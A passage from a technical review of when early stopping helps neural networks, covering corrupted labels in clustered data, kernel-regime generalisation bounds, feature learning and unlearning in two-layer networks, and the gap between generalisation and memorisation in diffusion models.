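The approximation has to hold until training stops, so the network must be wider if the weights have to move further. The random starting function can also add error to the predictions. Yang and Li (2024), in *Gradient Descent Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks with Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression*, remove this error by starting the hidden units in identical pairs with opposite signs $a_j$, which makes the initial output exactly zero. With the loss averaged over examples, their step size can be any constant below $2/u^2$, where $u$ is the maximum length of an input vector after appending a 1 to it.

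### Clustered inputs with corrupted labels

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, study inputs that form $K$ clusters of similar size. Each input lies within $\varepsilon_0$ of its cluster centre. All inputs in a cluster share a class, and the classes have numerical labels between $-1$ and 1 that differ by at least $\delta$. They allow up to a fraction $\rho$ of the labels in each cluster to be replaced, not necessarily at random, with those of other classes.

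Suppose a cluster contains ten inputs whose true label is 1, but one is labelled $-1$. The average label is 0.8. The nine correct labels differ from this average by 0.2 and the wrong one by $-1.8$. The network fits the average quickly because the ten inputs have nearly the same gradient, so their contributions add up. It fits the differences slowly because they sum to zero, so their contributions almost cancel, leaving a remainder proportional to $\varepsilon_0$.

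The Jacobian therefore has about $K$ large singular values, one for each cluster average, and the rest are small. After the fast phase, the network predicts about 0.8 for all ten inputs. This is closer to 1 than to $-1$, so the network classifies even the mislabelled input correctly.

The singular values also explain why the weights must move far to fit a wrong label. To change the predictions by an amount $E$ along a direction with singular value $s$, the weights must move at least $E/s$. If $s$ is 10 for the cluster averages and 0.1 for the differences, the weights must move 100 times as far to fit a difference as to fit an average of the same size. Fitting the difference also takes 10,000 times as long, because the speed is proportional to $s^2$.

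Li and colleagues prove a version of this without the linear approximation. If two inputs are at most $\varepsilon_0$ apart and their labels differ by at least $\delta$, the weights of a randomly initialised network must move a distance of order $\delta/\varepsilon_0$ to fit both, because the function does not start out steep and must become steep between the two inputs. For many corrupted labels, they give a larger bound of order $\sqrt{\rho n/K}\,\delta/\varepsilon_0$. This bound is on the total size of the weights, so it implies that they must move far only if the clusters are tight enough for the bound to exceed the size of the starting weights.

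Their main theorem covers a two-layer network with a smooth activation function. Let $C$ be the matrix of cluster centres, $\|C\|$ its largest singular value, and $\lambda(C)$ the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent-kernel matrix for the centres, which is larger when the centres are easier to tell apart. Up to constants and logarithms, the theorem requires

$$m \ge \frac{K^2\|C\|^4}{\lambda(C)^4}, \qquad \varepsilon_0 \le \frac{\delta\,\lambda(C)^2}{K^2}, \qquad \rho \le \frac{\delta}{8}.$$

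The constant 8 is exact. Training stops after about $\|C\|^2/\lambda(C)$ steps, with a step size proportional to $K/(n\|C\|^2)$. With high probability, the network then assigns the correct class to every input within $\varepsilon_0$ of a cluster centre, including all the mislabelled training inputs. If the centres are easy to tell apart, the required width is between about $K^2$ and $K^4$ and the number of steps is at most of order $K$, regardless of the number of examples.

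The limit on $\rho$ is easiest to derive when all inputs lie at their cluster centres. Corrupting a fraction $\rho$ of the labels then moves a cluster's average label by at most $2\rho$. The theorem allows prediction errors of up to twice that, $4\rho$, and this bound must not exceed half the gap between adjacent class labels. With two classes labelled $-1$ and 1, the guarantee covers up to 25% corrupted labels, although the average keeps the correct sign up to 50%. With ten evenly spaced classes, the guarantee covers only about 2.8%.

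Li and colleagues show that early stopping is unnecessary if the inputs in a cluster are identical. The network can't give different outputs for identical inputs, so its predictions stay correct however long training continues. Late overfitting in this model therefore depends on the small differences between inputs in the same cluster.

### Experiments with corrupted labels

To test the theory, Li and colleagues generated two clusters of 200 points each in 20 dimensions and trained a network with 1,000 hidden units. They randomised 30% of the labels, so about 15% were wrong, slightly more than the 12.5% that the theorem allows for classes labelled 0 and 1. The network classified the data well after a few iterations. At iteration 80, the losses on correctly labelled and mislabelled points had clearly different distributions. By iteration 4,500, the distributions overlapped because the network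 had fitted the wrong labels.

They also trained a four-layer network with 4.8 million weights on 50,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits. With half the labels randomised, the early-stopped network still assigned the true class to nearly all the training images. After 200 passes through the data, it had fitted almost all the corrupted labels and performed worse on test images. In a similar experiment with 20% label noise, *Towards Data-Algorithm Dependent Generalization* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) reports a test error of 2.88% at the best point in training and 19.9% at the end.

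The theory also assumes that the Jacobian has only a few large singular values. Li and colleagues checked this for a network with about 270,000 weights on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes and cars. Only 10 to 20 singular values were larger than a tenth of the largest one, and the distribution of singular values was similar before and after training.

### Three kinds of guarantee

The cluster theorem applies to problems in which nearby inputs always have the same true label. Three later results cover more general problems, each with a different trade-off between weak assumptions and a precise conclusion.

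Kuzborskij and Szepesvári (2021), in *Nonparametric Regression with Shallow Overparameterized Neural Networks Trained by GD*, study regression with a Lipschitz target, which is a function with bounded slope. Their proof compares each new input with the nearest training input and splits the error into three parts:

1. the change in the target between the two inputs;
2. the network's error at the training input;
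3. the change in the network's prediction between the two inputs.

The first and third parts are small if the inputs are close and neither function is steep. Kuzborskij and Szepesvári prove that a sufficiently wide trained network with a smooth activation function is not steep. Label noise therefore matters mainly through the second part.

Without label noise, the network can train to convergence, and its excess risk is then of order $n^{-2/(2+d)}$ for inputs with $d$ dimensions, the best possible rate for Lipschitz functions. With noise, Kuzborskij and Szepesvári use the stopping time of Yao and colleagues, $n^{1/(2r+2)}$ steps with a step size of 1. They can compute it without knowing the noise level or the kernel's eigenvalues. This stopping rule requires that the tangent kernel can represent the target with smoothness $r > 1/2$, so training never takes more than about $n^{1/3}$ steps.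 The rule also adds a term of order $n^{-(2r-1)/(2r+2)}$ to the risk bound. If $r$ is unknown, they suggest using a validation set, but they don't analyse that method.

In *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021) assume much less about the target. They study two-layer ReLU networks trained with the logistic loss on two classes. The inputs must be bounded, but the probability of each class can depend on the input in any way. The early-stopped networks are consistent, meaning that their logistic risk and zero-one error approach the lowest values any predictor could achieve as the data, width and training time grow together. Their predicted probabilities also approach the true ones.

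For a target excess logistic risk of $\varepsilon$, Ji and colleagues train for $1/(8\varepsilon)$ steps on about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples and keep the weights with the lowest training loss. The width must be about $1/\varepsilon^8$ if the learner knows how far a good solution lies from the starting weights, and about $1/\varepsilon^{40/3}$ otherwise. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, these widths are about 100 million and 20 trillion. These figures leave out the size of the weights that a good solution needs, which can grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The theorem therefore guarantees eventual success for every such problem, but it doesn't give a single rate that holds for all of them.

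Yang and Li make stronger assumptions about the target and obtain a faster rate. They study regression with bounded inputs and a target that the tangent kernel can represent with a limited total weight. They choose when to stop by applying Raskutti and colleagues' rule for kernels to the tangent kernel. A sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network then achieves the same rate as kernel regression. For inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, training takes about $n^{(d+1)/(2d+1)}$ steps, and the excess risk is of order $n^{-(d+1)/(2d+1)}$, the best possible for this class. Stopping at any fixed fraction of that time gives the same rate.

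Kuzborskij and Szepesvári's bound for noisy labels has a slow rate for targets that the kernel can represent. With $d = 10$ and a million examples, their rate of $n^{-2/(2+d)}$ is 0.1, while Yang and Li's rate gives about 0.0007, ignoring constants in both cases. Yang and Li call the result suboptimal because the bound includes the noise variance, but this is a weaker objection because the bound is for total test error, which always includes that variance.

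This table gives the orders of magnitude that the theorems require for a thousand examples with $d = 10$. The figures for Ji and colleagues use $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt n$, and those for Kuzborskij and Szepesvári assume that the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent-kernel matrix is about $d/n$.

| Result | Training steps | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Kuzborskij and Szepesvári | at most 10 | $3\times10^9$ |
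| Ji and colleagues, distance known | 4 | $10^{12}$ |
| Ji and colleagues, distance unknown | 4 | $10^{20}$ |
| Yang and Li | 37 | $10^{22}$ |

These widths are far larger than those of any practical network, although Yang and Li improve on two earlier proofs that need a width of at least order $n^{24}$. The requirements are sufficient conditions, so narrower networks may behave the same way, but the theorems do not prove it.

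Xu and colleagues show that early stopping in linear regression can work over a wide range of stopping times. If the eigenvalues follow a power law $i^{-a}$ with $a > 1$, the excess risk goes to zero for any stopping time that grows without limit but more slowly than $n$, such as $\log n$ or $\sqrt n$. The excess risk at convergence does not go to zero. The proof assumes that the features are independent after rescaling, which is generally not true of a network's tangent features.

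### The cost of fitting every label in one dimension

The consistency theorem shows that early stopping can work, but not that it is necessary. Ji and colleagues give a partial argument for its necessity when the input is a single number. They consider classifiers that fit every training label and, whenever two neighbouring training inputs have the same label, predict that label everywhere between them.

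Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over an interval, and each has the label $+1$ with probability 0.8. The best classifier always predicts $+1$ and is wrong 20% of the time. In 4% of neighbouring pairs, both labels are $-1$, and the interpolating classifier must predict $-1$ between the two inputs. These gaps cover 4% of the interval on average, and within them the classifier is wrong 80% of the time instead of 20%. Its excess error is therefore at least $0.04 \times 0.6 = 0.024$ on average. More data makes each gap smaller but creates more of them, so the excess error does not fall to zero.

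A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training input does even worse, with an excess error of 0.12. A majority vote among several neighbours no longer fits every training label, and it solves the problem if the number of neighbours grows slowly with the data, for example in proportion to $\log n$.

Ji and colleagues do not prove that trained networks behave this way between training inputs, and the argument does not extend to higher dimensions, where a wrong label may affect only a tiny region. Köhler and Krzyżak showed in 2019 that, for any large enough sample size, there are noisy problems on which interpolating networks have an excess risk above a fixed constant. But in their examples, the same input can occur more than once.

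*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, for a fixed input dimension, infinitely wide networks with early stopping achieve the best possible rate for adversarial risk, which is the risk when an adversary can shift test inputs slightly. For the interpolating solution with the smallest norm, this risk grows without limit. The steepness argument suggests that this happens because inputs with conflicting labels move closer together as the data become denser, so a function that fits them all has to become steeper.

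Even with noisy labels, however, the need for early stopping can depend on the kernel, as in the model of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová.

### Deeper networks and data-based stopping

Since 2025, several papers have extended these guarantees beyond two layers. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with $L$ layers and assumes that the tangent features separate the two classes with a margin $\gamma$. If the step size times the number of steps is proportional to $n$, the average logistic risk over the training path is of order $L^6/(n\gamma^2)$. The required width is of order $L^{16}/\gamma^8$. Both rates omit logarithmic factors. Earlier bounds for deep networks grew exponentially with depth.

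The margin assumption rules out label noise, so this theorem does not cover overfitting to wrong labels. Its training time of order $n$ balances the error from incomplete training against the error from limited data.

Two papers from June 2026 study regression, where the kernel theory does allow for noise. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* extends the optimal rates from shallow to deep networks, for both gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* also obtains optimal rates for both methods by showing that the trained network stays close to kernel gradient descent.

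The choice of stopping time now also depends less on unknown quantities. *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks* (2026) applies a smoothed discrepancy principle to two-layer networks in the fixed-feature regime. With an adjustment by a factor logarithmic in the width, the rule achieves optimal guarantees.

### Networks whose features change

These theorems do not describe networks that learn new features. The architecture and the random starting weights determine the tangent kernel before training begins, so the labels do not affect which patterns the network learns quickly. If the target depends on only two of a hundred inputs, a network that changes its features, unlike a fixed kernel, can learn to concentrate on those two.

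The factor $1/\sqrt m$ in front of the sum helps keep the features fixed. With a factor of $1/m$, every hidden unit would have to move by order 1 to change the output by order 1, so the features would change too. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) uses the $1/m$ factor with small starting weights. It criticises the cluster theorem because the weights stay so close to their starting values that the theorem cannot capture feature learning.

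Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak found that the singular values they measured on CIFAR-10 were similar in size before and after training. The corresponding directions, which determine which patterns the network fits first, may still have changed, so the measurements do not show whether practical networks keep their features fixed. Ji and colleagues analyse only the stage of training before feature learning begins, and they leave open whether early-stopped networks that learn features can outperform fixed features in general.

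## Networks that learn features first and overfit later

When a network of width $m$ has its output scaled by $1/m$ and second-layer weights of ordinary size, its features change during training. Montanari and Urbani find that such a network learns the useful features first, fits label noise only much later, at times of order $m$ or beyond, and then loses most of those features.

### A target with one hidden direction

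The network trains both layers of

$$f(x) = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x).$$

Each first-layer vector $w_j$ keeps length 1, so training changes only its direction. All the second-layer weights $a_j$ start at the same value $a_0$. The inputs are Gaussian vectors in $d$ dimensions with no preferred direction, and the labels are

$$y = \varphi(u^\top x) + \varepsilon,$$

where $u$ is a fixed unit vector, $\varphi$ is a nonlinear function with a linear component, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\tau^2$. Of all the directions in the input space, only $u$ matters for the label. Feature learning here means that the hidden units turn towards $u$, so that the alignment $v = w_j^\top u$ rises from about 0 towards 1.

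The ratio $\alpha = n/(md)$ is the number of examples divided by the number of first-layer weights. In the main simulations $\alpha$ is 0.3, or about three weights per label. Training is gradient flow on half the mean squared error, with the gradient multiplied by $n/d$. This factor only rescales time, but it matters when comparing networks trained on different amounts of data.

### What dynamical mean field theory computes

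Tracking every weight would require more than $md$ coupled equations. Dynamical mean field theory, a method from statistical physics, instead gives equations for a few averages: the typical second-layer weight $a(t)$, the alignment $v(t)$ and the overlaps between hidden units. When $n$ and $d$ are very large, these averages barely depend on the particular training set, and the training and test errors can be calculated from them.

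The equations must also include the overlap between a hidden unit's weights at one time and its weights at every earlier time. The network trains on the same examples repeatedly, so its current errors depend on how much of each label it has already fitted.

Montanari and Urbani make the equations manageable by treating the error on each example as a Gaussian random function of the weights, with the correct mean and covariance. They solve the resulting equations numerically for finite widths, then study the limit of large $m$ with $\alpha$ fixed.

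### Three phases from a small start

Suppose $a_0$ is a constant such as 1, whatever the width.

At times of order 1, the hidden units turn towards $u$, the second-layer weights adjust, and training and test error fall together. If the target function $\varphi$ equals the activation $\sigma$, both $a$ and $v$ approach 1. Every hidden unit then roughly computes the target $\sigma(u^\top x)$, and test error approaches its floor of $\tau^2$.

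Test error then enters a long plateau, at training times well above 1 but well below $m$, while training error slowly falls and the second-layer weights slowly grow. The best time to stop is around the end of the first phase, but stopping later on the plateau raises test error only slightly.

At times of order $m$ or later, the second-layer weights reach order $\sqrt m$ and the network interpolates the noisy labels, while $v$ falls to order $1/\sqrt m$. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning. In their numerical solutions, the product $av$ stays close to 1, so the linear part of the network's response to $u$, which is proportional to $av$, remains. The quadratic and cubic parts are proportional to $av^2$ and $av^3$, and both vanish as the width grows.

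One of their simulated cases shows the size of the damage. The target and activation are the same function, 84% of its variance is in the linear part, and $\tau = 0.3$. Their formulas give these test errors for very wide networks (as mean squared errors, without the factor of one half):

| Predictor | Test error |
|---|---|
| Always predict zero | 1.157 |
| End of the first phase | 0.090 |
| Best linear predictor | 0.257 |
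| Network at interpolation | between 0.257 and 0.300 |

Training to convergence therefore roughly triples the test error and leaves the network no better than a linear model.

### Why small weights cannot fit the noise

When all hidden units point along $u$, their outputs add up, and second-layer weights of about 1 are enough to produce the target. Fitting noise requires hidden units that point in many unrelated directions. Their outputs partly cancel, so the sum of $m$ of them is of order $\sqrt m$ rather than $m$. The network divides this sum by $m$, so the second-layer weights must be of order $\sqrt m$ to give an output of order 1.

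A theorem that Bartlett proved in 1996 makes this precise. Let $\bar a$ be the average absolute second-layer weight and $L$ the steepest slope of the activation. The theorem bounds how strongly the network's outputs can correlate with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\tau$ on the training inputs. On average over the noise, even the best choice of weights achieves at most

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \varepsilon_i f(x_i) \le \tau L\bar a\sqrt{\frac dn}.$$

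A network that interpolates pure noise has $f(x_i) = \varepsilon_i$, so the left side is about $\tau^2$. It follows that

$$\bar a \ge \frac{\tau}{L}\sqrt{\frac nd} = \frac{\tau}{L}\sqrt{\alpha m}.$$

With $L = 1$, $\tau = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, the average weight must be at least 1.6 for 100 hidden units and 16 for 10,000. Weights that start near 1 have further to grow in the wider network.

The second-layer weights grow slowly enough for the rest of the network to adjust as they change. Throughout the last phase, the training and test errors are close to the values they would reach if $a$ stayed at its current size. The ratio $a/\sqrt m$ therefore indicates how far overfitting has gone. A network whose second-layer weights are fixed below a threshold that depends on $\alpha$ and the noise never interpolates, so capping those weights should have much the same effect as stopping early.

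### Why a large start skips the useful phase

If the second-layer weights start at $a_0 = \gamma_0\sqrt m$, the factor $a_0/m$ becomes $\gamma_0/\sqrt m$, which is the scaling used in fixed-feature theory. The network can then learn the best linear approximation to the target at times of order $1/m$, with only tiny changes in the first-layer vectors.

At times of order 1, the first-layer vectors move far, but perpendicular to $u$. Training error falls while test error stays the same. If $\gamma_0$ is above the interpolation threshold, the network fits all the noise in this phase. Otherwise, it does so only at times of order $m$, when the second-layer weights have grown.

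In the case from the table, the lowest test error on this path is about $0.257 + 0.167\gamma_0^2$, compared with 0.090 from a small start. No stopping time can close this gap, because the network never aligns with $u$ during training. At least in this model, an early-stopped network that learns features outperforms one with fixed features. Ji and colleagues had left open whether this is true in general.

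The nonlinear part of the target also acts as noise for the network with large initialisation. The network has to memorise that part label by label, so the size of the weights it needs to interpolate the training data depends on $\tau^2$ plus the variance that a linear model cannot explain.

### Wider networks also get more data

The result that larger networks overfit later assumes that $\alpha$ and $d$ are fixed, so the number of training examples, $n = \alpha md$, grows in proportion to the width $m$. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $d = 200$, a network with 100 hidden units trains on 6,000 examples and one with 1,000 hidden units trains on 60,000. The delay is therefore not an effect of width alone. Bartlett's bound is consistent with this, since the weight size it requires depends on $n/d$ and not directly on $m$.

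Montanari and Urbani also consider the case where $n/d$ stays fixed as the network widens. They train on pure noise of variance 1 with every second-layer weight held at 1. For the activation they test, very wide networks interpolate whenever $n/d$ is below about 1.18, and the weights do not need to grow.

Interpolation still takes a time of order $m$ in their units, which might look like the same delay. But the speed of feature learning in the first phase is proportional to $\alpha$, and with $n/d$ fixed, $\alpha$ shrinks as $1/m$. Feature learning should therefore take a time of order $m$ as well, leaving no separation that grows with width. (Diffusion models, too, memorise later when they have more training data.)

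### What is proved and what is simulated

Two of Montanari and Urbani's results are theorems about the actual network, without the Gaussian approximation. The first shows that, with high probability, no second-layer weight exceeds $a_0 + a_1t$ in absolute value, where $a_1$ does not depend on the width. For bounded activations, the gap between test and training error is then at most a constant times

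$$\frac{(a_0+a_1t)^2}{\sqrt m}.$$

This guarantees a small gap only at times well below $m^{1/4}$. For a network with 10,000 hidden units, $m^{1/4}$ is 10, while in the heuristic analysis overfitting occurs at times of order 10,000.

The second theorem shows that the simple equations for the first phase describe the real network accurately up to a time of order $(\log m)^{1/3}$. That covers any fixed time if the network is wide enough, but hardly any of the plateau.

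The conclusions that the network eventually overfits and loses the hidden direction come from the approximate equations and from simulations, not from either theorem. Montanari and Urbani trained two-layer networks by stochastic gradient descent with $d = 200$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, and compared the networks' weights and errors with the theory's predictions. In similar runs on pure noise, the predictions were accurate even though the theory assumes Gaussian errors and infinitely small steps.

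The exact timing of the last phase is less certain. For finite widths, the first correction to $a(t)$ grows like $t/m$, which explains why the early description fails at times of order $m$. This correction alone accounts for a change of order 1 in the weights, but not for growth to $\sqrt m$. The larger growth appears in the numerical solutions, which cover too few widths to determine how long the transition lasts.

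### Flipped labels in a convolutional network

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* proves a similar order of learning for classification. Each input has two patches. The signal patch is $y\mu$, a fixed vector $\mu$ multiplied by the true label $y = \pm1$. The noise patch $\xi$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma_\xi^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions, independent of the label and unique to each example. Random flips make a constant fraction of the training labels wrong. The model is a two-layer convolutional ReLU network with small starting weights and a second layer fixed at $\pm1/m$, trained with the logistic loss.

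Throughout training, each first-layer weight vector is its starting value plus a multiple $\gamma$ of the signal and a multiple $\rho_i$ of each training example's noise patch. So $\gamma$ measures how much of the signal the network has learned, and $\rho_i$ how far it has memorised example $i$. Every example contributes to $\gamma$, with the mislabelled ones pulling the wrong way, whereas only example $i$ contributes to $\rho_i$. If a fraction $p$ of the labels are wrong, the update equations imply that $\gamma$ initially grows faster than $\rho_i$ by a factor of about

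$$\frac{1-2p}{2}\cdot\frac{n\|\mu\|^2}{\sigma_\xi^2d}.$$

The factor of one half arises because each hidden unit responds to the signal from only one of the two classes. The paper's synthetic experiment uses 100 examples, 2,000 dimensions, a signal of length 20 and 10% flipped labels. In this setting, $\gamma$ initially grows about eight times as fast.

At the end of the first stage, the signal outweighs the memorised noise on every training example, so the network assigns even the mislabelled ones their true class. Stopping there gives a test error of at most $\exp(-d/(C'n))$ for a constant $C'$, which is tiny because the theorem requires $d$ to be at least of order $n^2$. The training loss at that point is at most $\ln 2$ on every correctly labelled example and at least $\ln 2$ on every mislabelled one, so a practitioner could also use it to find the bad labels.

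In the second stage, the correctly labelled examples have small losses and contribute little to the gradient, while the mislabelled ones still contribute a lot. The training loss can approach zero only if the network fits a constant fraction of the wrong labels, which it does by memorising those examples' noise patches. The test error is then at least half the smaller of the two classes' flip probabilities, so if 20% of each class is mislabelled, the test error is at least 10%. Without flipped labels, the network fits all the training examples and its test error stays small.

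The bound on the late test error relies on an unusual test distribution. The noise patch in each test input is a randomly chosen training patch plus fresh noise, which is meant to imitate spurious features that recur in real data. If the noise patches were new, memorisation might do much less harm, because in high dimensions a new patch is nearly orthogonal to all the training patches. The finding that the network learns features before it memorises noise does not depend on this test distribution.

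The model also does not have a stopping window that widens with the network. In the theorem, the time when the first stage ends and the time limit for convergence are both proportional to $nm$. The end of the first stage also depends on quantities the learner does not know, so the paper suggests using validation accuracy to choose when to stop.

A deeper, VGG-type network also learned features first and overfit later when trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 20% of labels flipped. Its accuracy on the mislabelled images first fell and then rose to 100%, which confirms that it memorised them late. However, memorisation did little harm to the larger, deeper networks of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová.

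### Losing a feature without overfitting

A network can lose a hidden direction even when it has no training noise to memorise. *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2026) studies a very wide two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent on a fresh batch at every step. The alignment with $u$ rises quickly, then, under some conditions, falls slowly to zero while the second-layer weights grow without limit. As in Montanari and Urbani's model, the product $av$ settles at a constant that preserves the linear part of the target.

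Here the cause is a mismatch between the target and the activation. Suppose both have a positive linear part, but the quadratic part is negative in the target and positive in the activation. The second-layer weights all start equal and positive, so hidden units aligned with $u$ produce a quadratic term with the wrong sign, of size proportional to $av^2$. The network can shrink this term without changing the linear part, $av$, by lowering $v$ and raising $a$. As it does so, test error keeps falling towards that of a network that has learned only the linear part.

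Feature unlearning alone is therefore not a reason to stop training. In Montanari and Urbani's worked case, the target and activation match, and the solution to the first-phase equations converges to full alignment, so the later decline in $u$ comes from fitting a finite training set. When the target and activation don't match, more data would not prevent the unlearning.

Imai and colleagues also find that, when the target and activation satisfy the theorem's conditions, sufficiently large starting weights $a_0$ lead to unlearning, while smaller ones may allow the network to keep the feature. The theorem describes an idealised limit in which the alignment adjusts infinitely faster than the second-layer weights. Simulations of networks with 500 and 1,000 hidden units showed the same slow loss of alignment.

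### When overfitting comes first

Montanari and Urbani assume that the target has a linear component, which gives gradient descent information about $u$ from the first step. A target such as $y = (u^\top x)^2$ gives no such early information, because $x$ and $-x$ have the same label. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, prove that after any fixed number of gradient steps, the weights remain almost orthogonal to such a hidden direction when $n$ and $d$ are large. The network already overfits its training data to some extent during those steps.

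Learning $u$ then depends on the curvature of the training loss. If $n/d$ is above a threshold, the loss has negative curvature along a direction correlated with $u$, and gradient descent can slowly follow it. Montanari and Wang prove that this direction appears at the threshold, and their simulations support the hypothesis that it drives the later learning.

One simulation trained a single hidden unit on this target with 5,000 dimensions, 17.5 examples per dimension and no label noise. Training loss fell first, while test loss stayed near its starting value. The unit learned $u$ only later, and the gap between test and training loss then closed. A rule that stopped training when the gap opened would have ended the run before the unit learned anything useful. The simulated network had far more examples than weights, but the theory of the threshold also covers wide networks.

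## Diffusion models: a window that grows with the training set

Diffusion models, which generate images and other data, usually learn to produce good new samples before they begin to reproduce their training examples. In most experiments so far, the time before copying begins grows in proportion to the number of training examples, while the time needed to produce good samples does not. A larger dataset therefore allows a longer period in which to stop training, although the choice of optimiser can remove much of that advantage.

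### From noise to images

Training a diffusion model starts by adding random noise to the training images. If $x$ is an image and $\xi$ is Gaussian noise with the same number of pixels, the noisy image is

$$u = \rho x + \sigma \xi, \qquad \rho^2 + \sigma^2 = 1.$$

In this formula $\sigma$ measures the noise added to images, not label noise. The image is almost intact when $\sigma$ is near 0 and almost pure noise when $\sigma$ is near 1. The network learns to predict $\xi$ from $u$ at many noise levels by minimising the average squared error. To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

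Predicting the noise is equivalent to estimating the score function, the gradient of the log probability density of noisy images. The score points from a noisy image towards more likely ones, and it equals

$$s(u) = \frac{\rho\,\mathbb E[x\mid u] - u}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\mathbb E[x\mid u]$ is the average of the clean images that could have produced $u$, weighted by their probability. If this average runs over the whole source distribution, $s$ is the population score, and a sampler that follows it generates new images from that distribution.

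### Why a perfect fit copies the training set

The training loss only involves the $n$ training images $x_1,\dots,x_n$. A network that minimised it perfectly would therefore average over those images alone:

$$\mathbb E[x\mid u] = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i(u)\,x_i, \qquad w_i(u) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\|u-\rho x_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This gives the empirical score. Suppose the "images" are single numbers and the training set contains only $1$ and $-1$. For a noisy input of 0.3 at $\sigma = 0.8$, the weights are 0.64 and 0.36, so the estimate is 0.27, which lies between the two examples. At $\sigma = 0.2$, the weight on $-1$ is less than one in a million, and the estimate is almost exactly 1. Sampling ends at low noise, so the sampler outputs a training example. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, note that the empirical score always reproduces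 training examples in this way unless $n$ grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

Early stopping serves a different purpose here than in regression with noisy labels. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* that a diffusion model's regression problem is effectively noiseless around the empirical score in high dimensions. The danger is that the network accurately fits the wrong function, not that it fits random errors in the labels.

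### Two times and a test for copies

During training, a diffusion model first produces good new samples at the generalisation time and first produces copies of training examples at the memorisation time. The stopping window is the period between them.

Researchers usually measure sample quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real images after an image-recognition network has processed them. A lower FID is better. To detect copies, Bonnaire and colleagues find the two training images closest to each generated image and divide the smaller distance by the larger. They count the generated image as a copy if this ratio is below 1/3. For example, an image at distances 2 and 9 has a ratio of 0.22 and counts as a copy, while one at distances 6 and 9 has a ratio of 0.67 and does not.

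The test flags a generated image that is unusually close to a single training example. It can miss a copy of an image that appears twice in the training set, because the copy is then equally close to two examples. Changing the threshold did not alter how memorisation time depended on $n$.

### Faces at 32 by 32 pixels

Bonnaire and colleagues trained diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 images from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, which they converted to greyscale and reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. Their standard model was a U-Net, a convolutional network common in diffusion models, with about 4 million parameters. They used stochastic gradient descent with momentum and generated 10,000 images at each of 40 points during training.

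Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 steps for every size of training set. Copying began after about $300n$ steps. Together, the two figures imply these windows:

| Training images $n$ | Good samples from | Copies from | Length of window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100,000 | 38,000 | none |
| 333 | 100,000 | 100,000 | none |
| 512 | 100,000 | 154,000 | 54,000 |
| 1,024 | 100,000 | 307,000 | 207,000 |
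| 4,096 | 100,000 | 1.23 million | 1.13 million |
| 32,768 | 100,000 | 9.83 million | 9.73 million |

The window closes at about 333 images. With fewer, the model starts copying before its samples have become as good as they will get. The run with 1,024 images fits the table: after 190,000 steps the FID was 35.1 and the test found no copies, while after 1.62 million steps 47.2% of the samples were copies. (Finding none among 10,000 samples is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03%.)

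The last row is an extrapolation. Bonnaire and colleagues trained on 32,768 images for 11 million steps, and the test loss was still close to the training loss at the end. With smaller training sets, the two losses separated some time before copying began, and the step at which they separated was also proportional to $n$. But the eventual gap between them shrinks as $n$ grows, so the largest run does not show a clear onset of separation.

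### Repetition, width and capacity

Repetition alone does not explain why copying starts later with larger training sets. The batch size was 512 for all but the smallest sets, so after $300n$ steps training has used each image about 154,000 times, whatever $n$ is. This would fit a network that memorises an image once it has seen it often enough. To test this, Bonnaire and colleagues used training sets of 128 to 512 images with the whole set in every batch. Each image then contributes to every step, so repetition alone would make copying start at the same step for every $n$, but copying still started later in proportion to $n$.

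This control covers only small training sets, and other evidence on batch size is mixed. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) also reports almost the same memorisation time with small and full batches. However, *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) reports that, for batch sizes from 16 to 128 on CIFAR-10, the time before memorisation began was inversely proportional to batch size, as expected if repetition drives memorisation. One possible explanation, which neither study tests, is that gradients from such small batches are noisy, so a larger batch makes each step more effective until the noise no longer matters.

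Wider networks produce good samples sooner, but they also start copying training images sooner. Bonnaire and colleagues set the base width $W$ of the U-Net (its number of channels at full resolution) to 16, 32 and 64, which gave 1, 4 and 16 million parameters. Both times were inversely proportional to $W$, with the generalisation time at about $3\times10^6/W$ steps. Doubling the standard width of 32 therefore brings good samples forward to about 47,000 steps and copying to about $150n$ steps. This halves the window, but the smallest training set with a window stays near 300 images.

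Enough data can remove the need for early stopping. Above a certain number of training images, a network of a given size lacks the capacity to represent a separate pull towards each one, so it never memorises them. Bonnaire and colleagues call this architectural regularisation. Measuring the threshold directly for their U-Nets would require training to convergence, so they instead found the smallest training set for which the networks produced no copies after one, three and eight times the generalisation time. This size grew with training time, and they expect it to converge to the threshold. In their theoretical model, the threshold is one training example per random feature, and some overfitting remains even above it.

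### Half a billion parameters, and text

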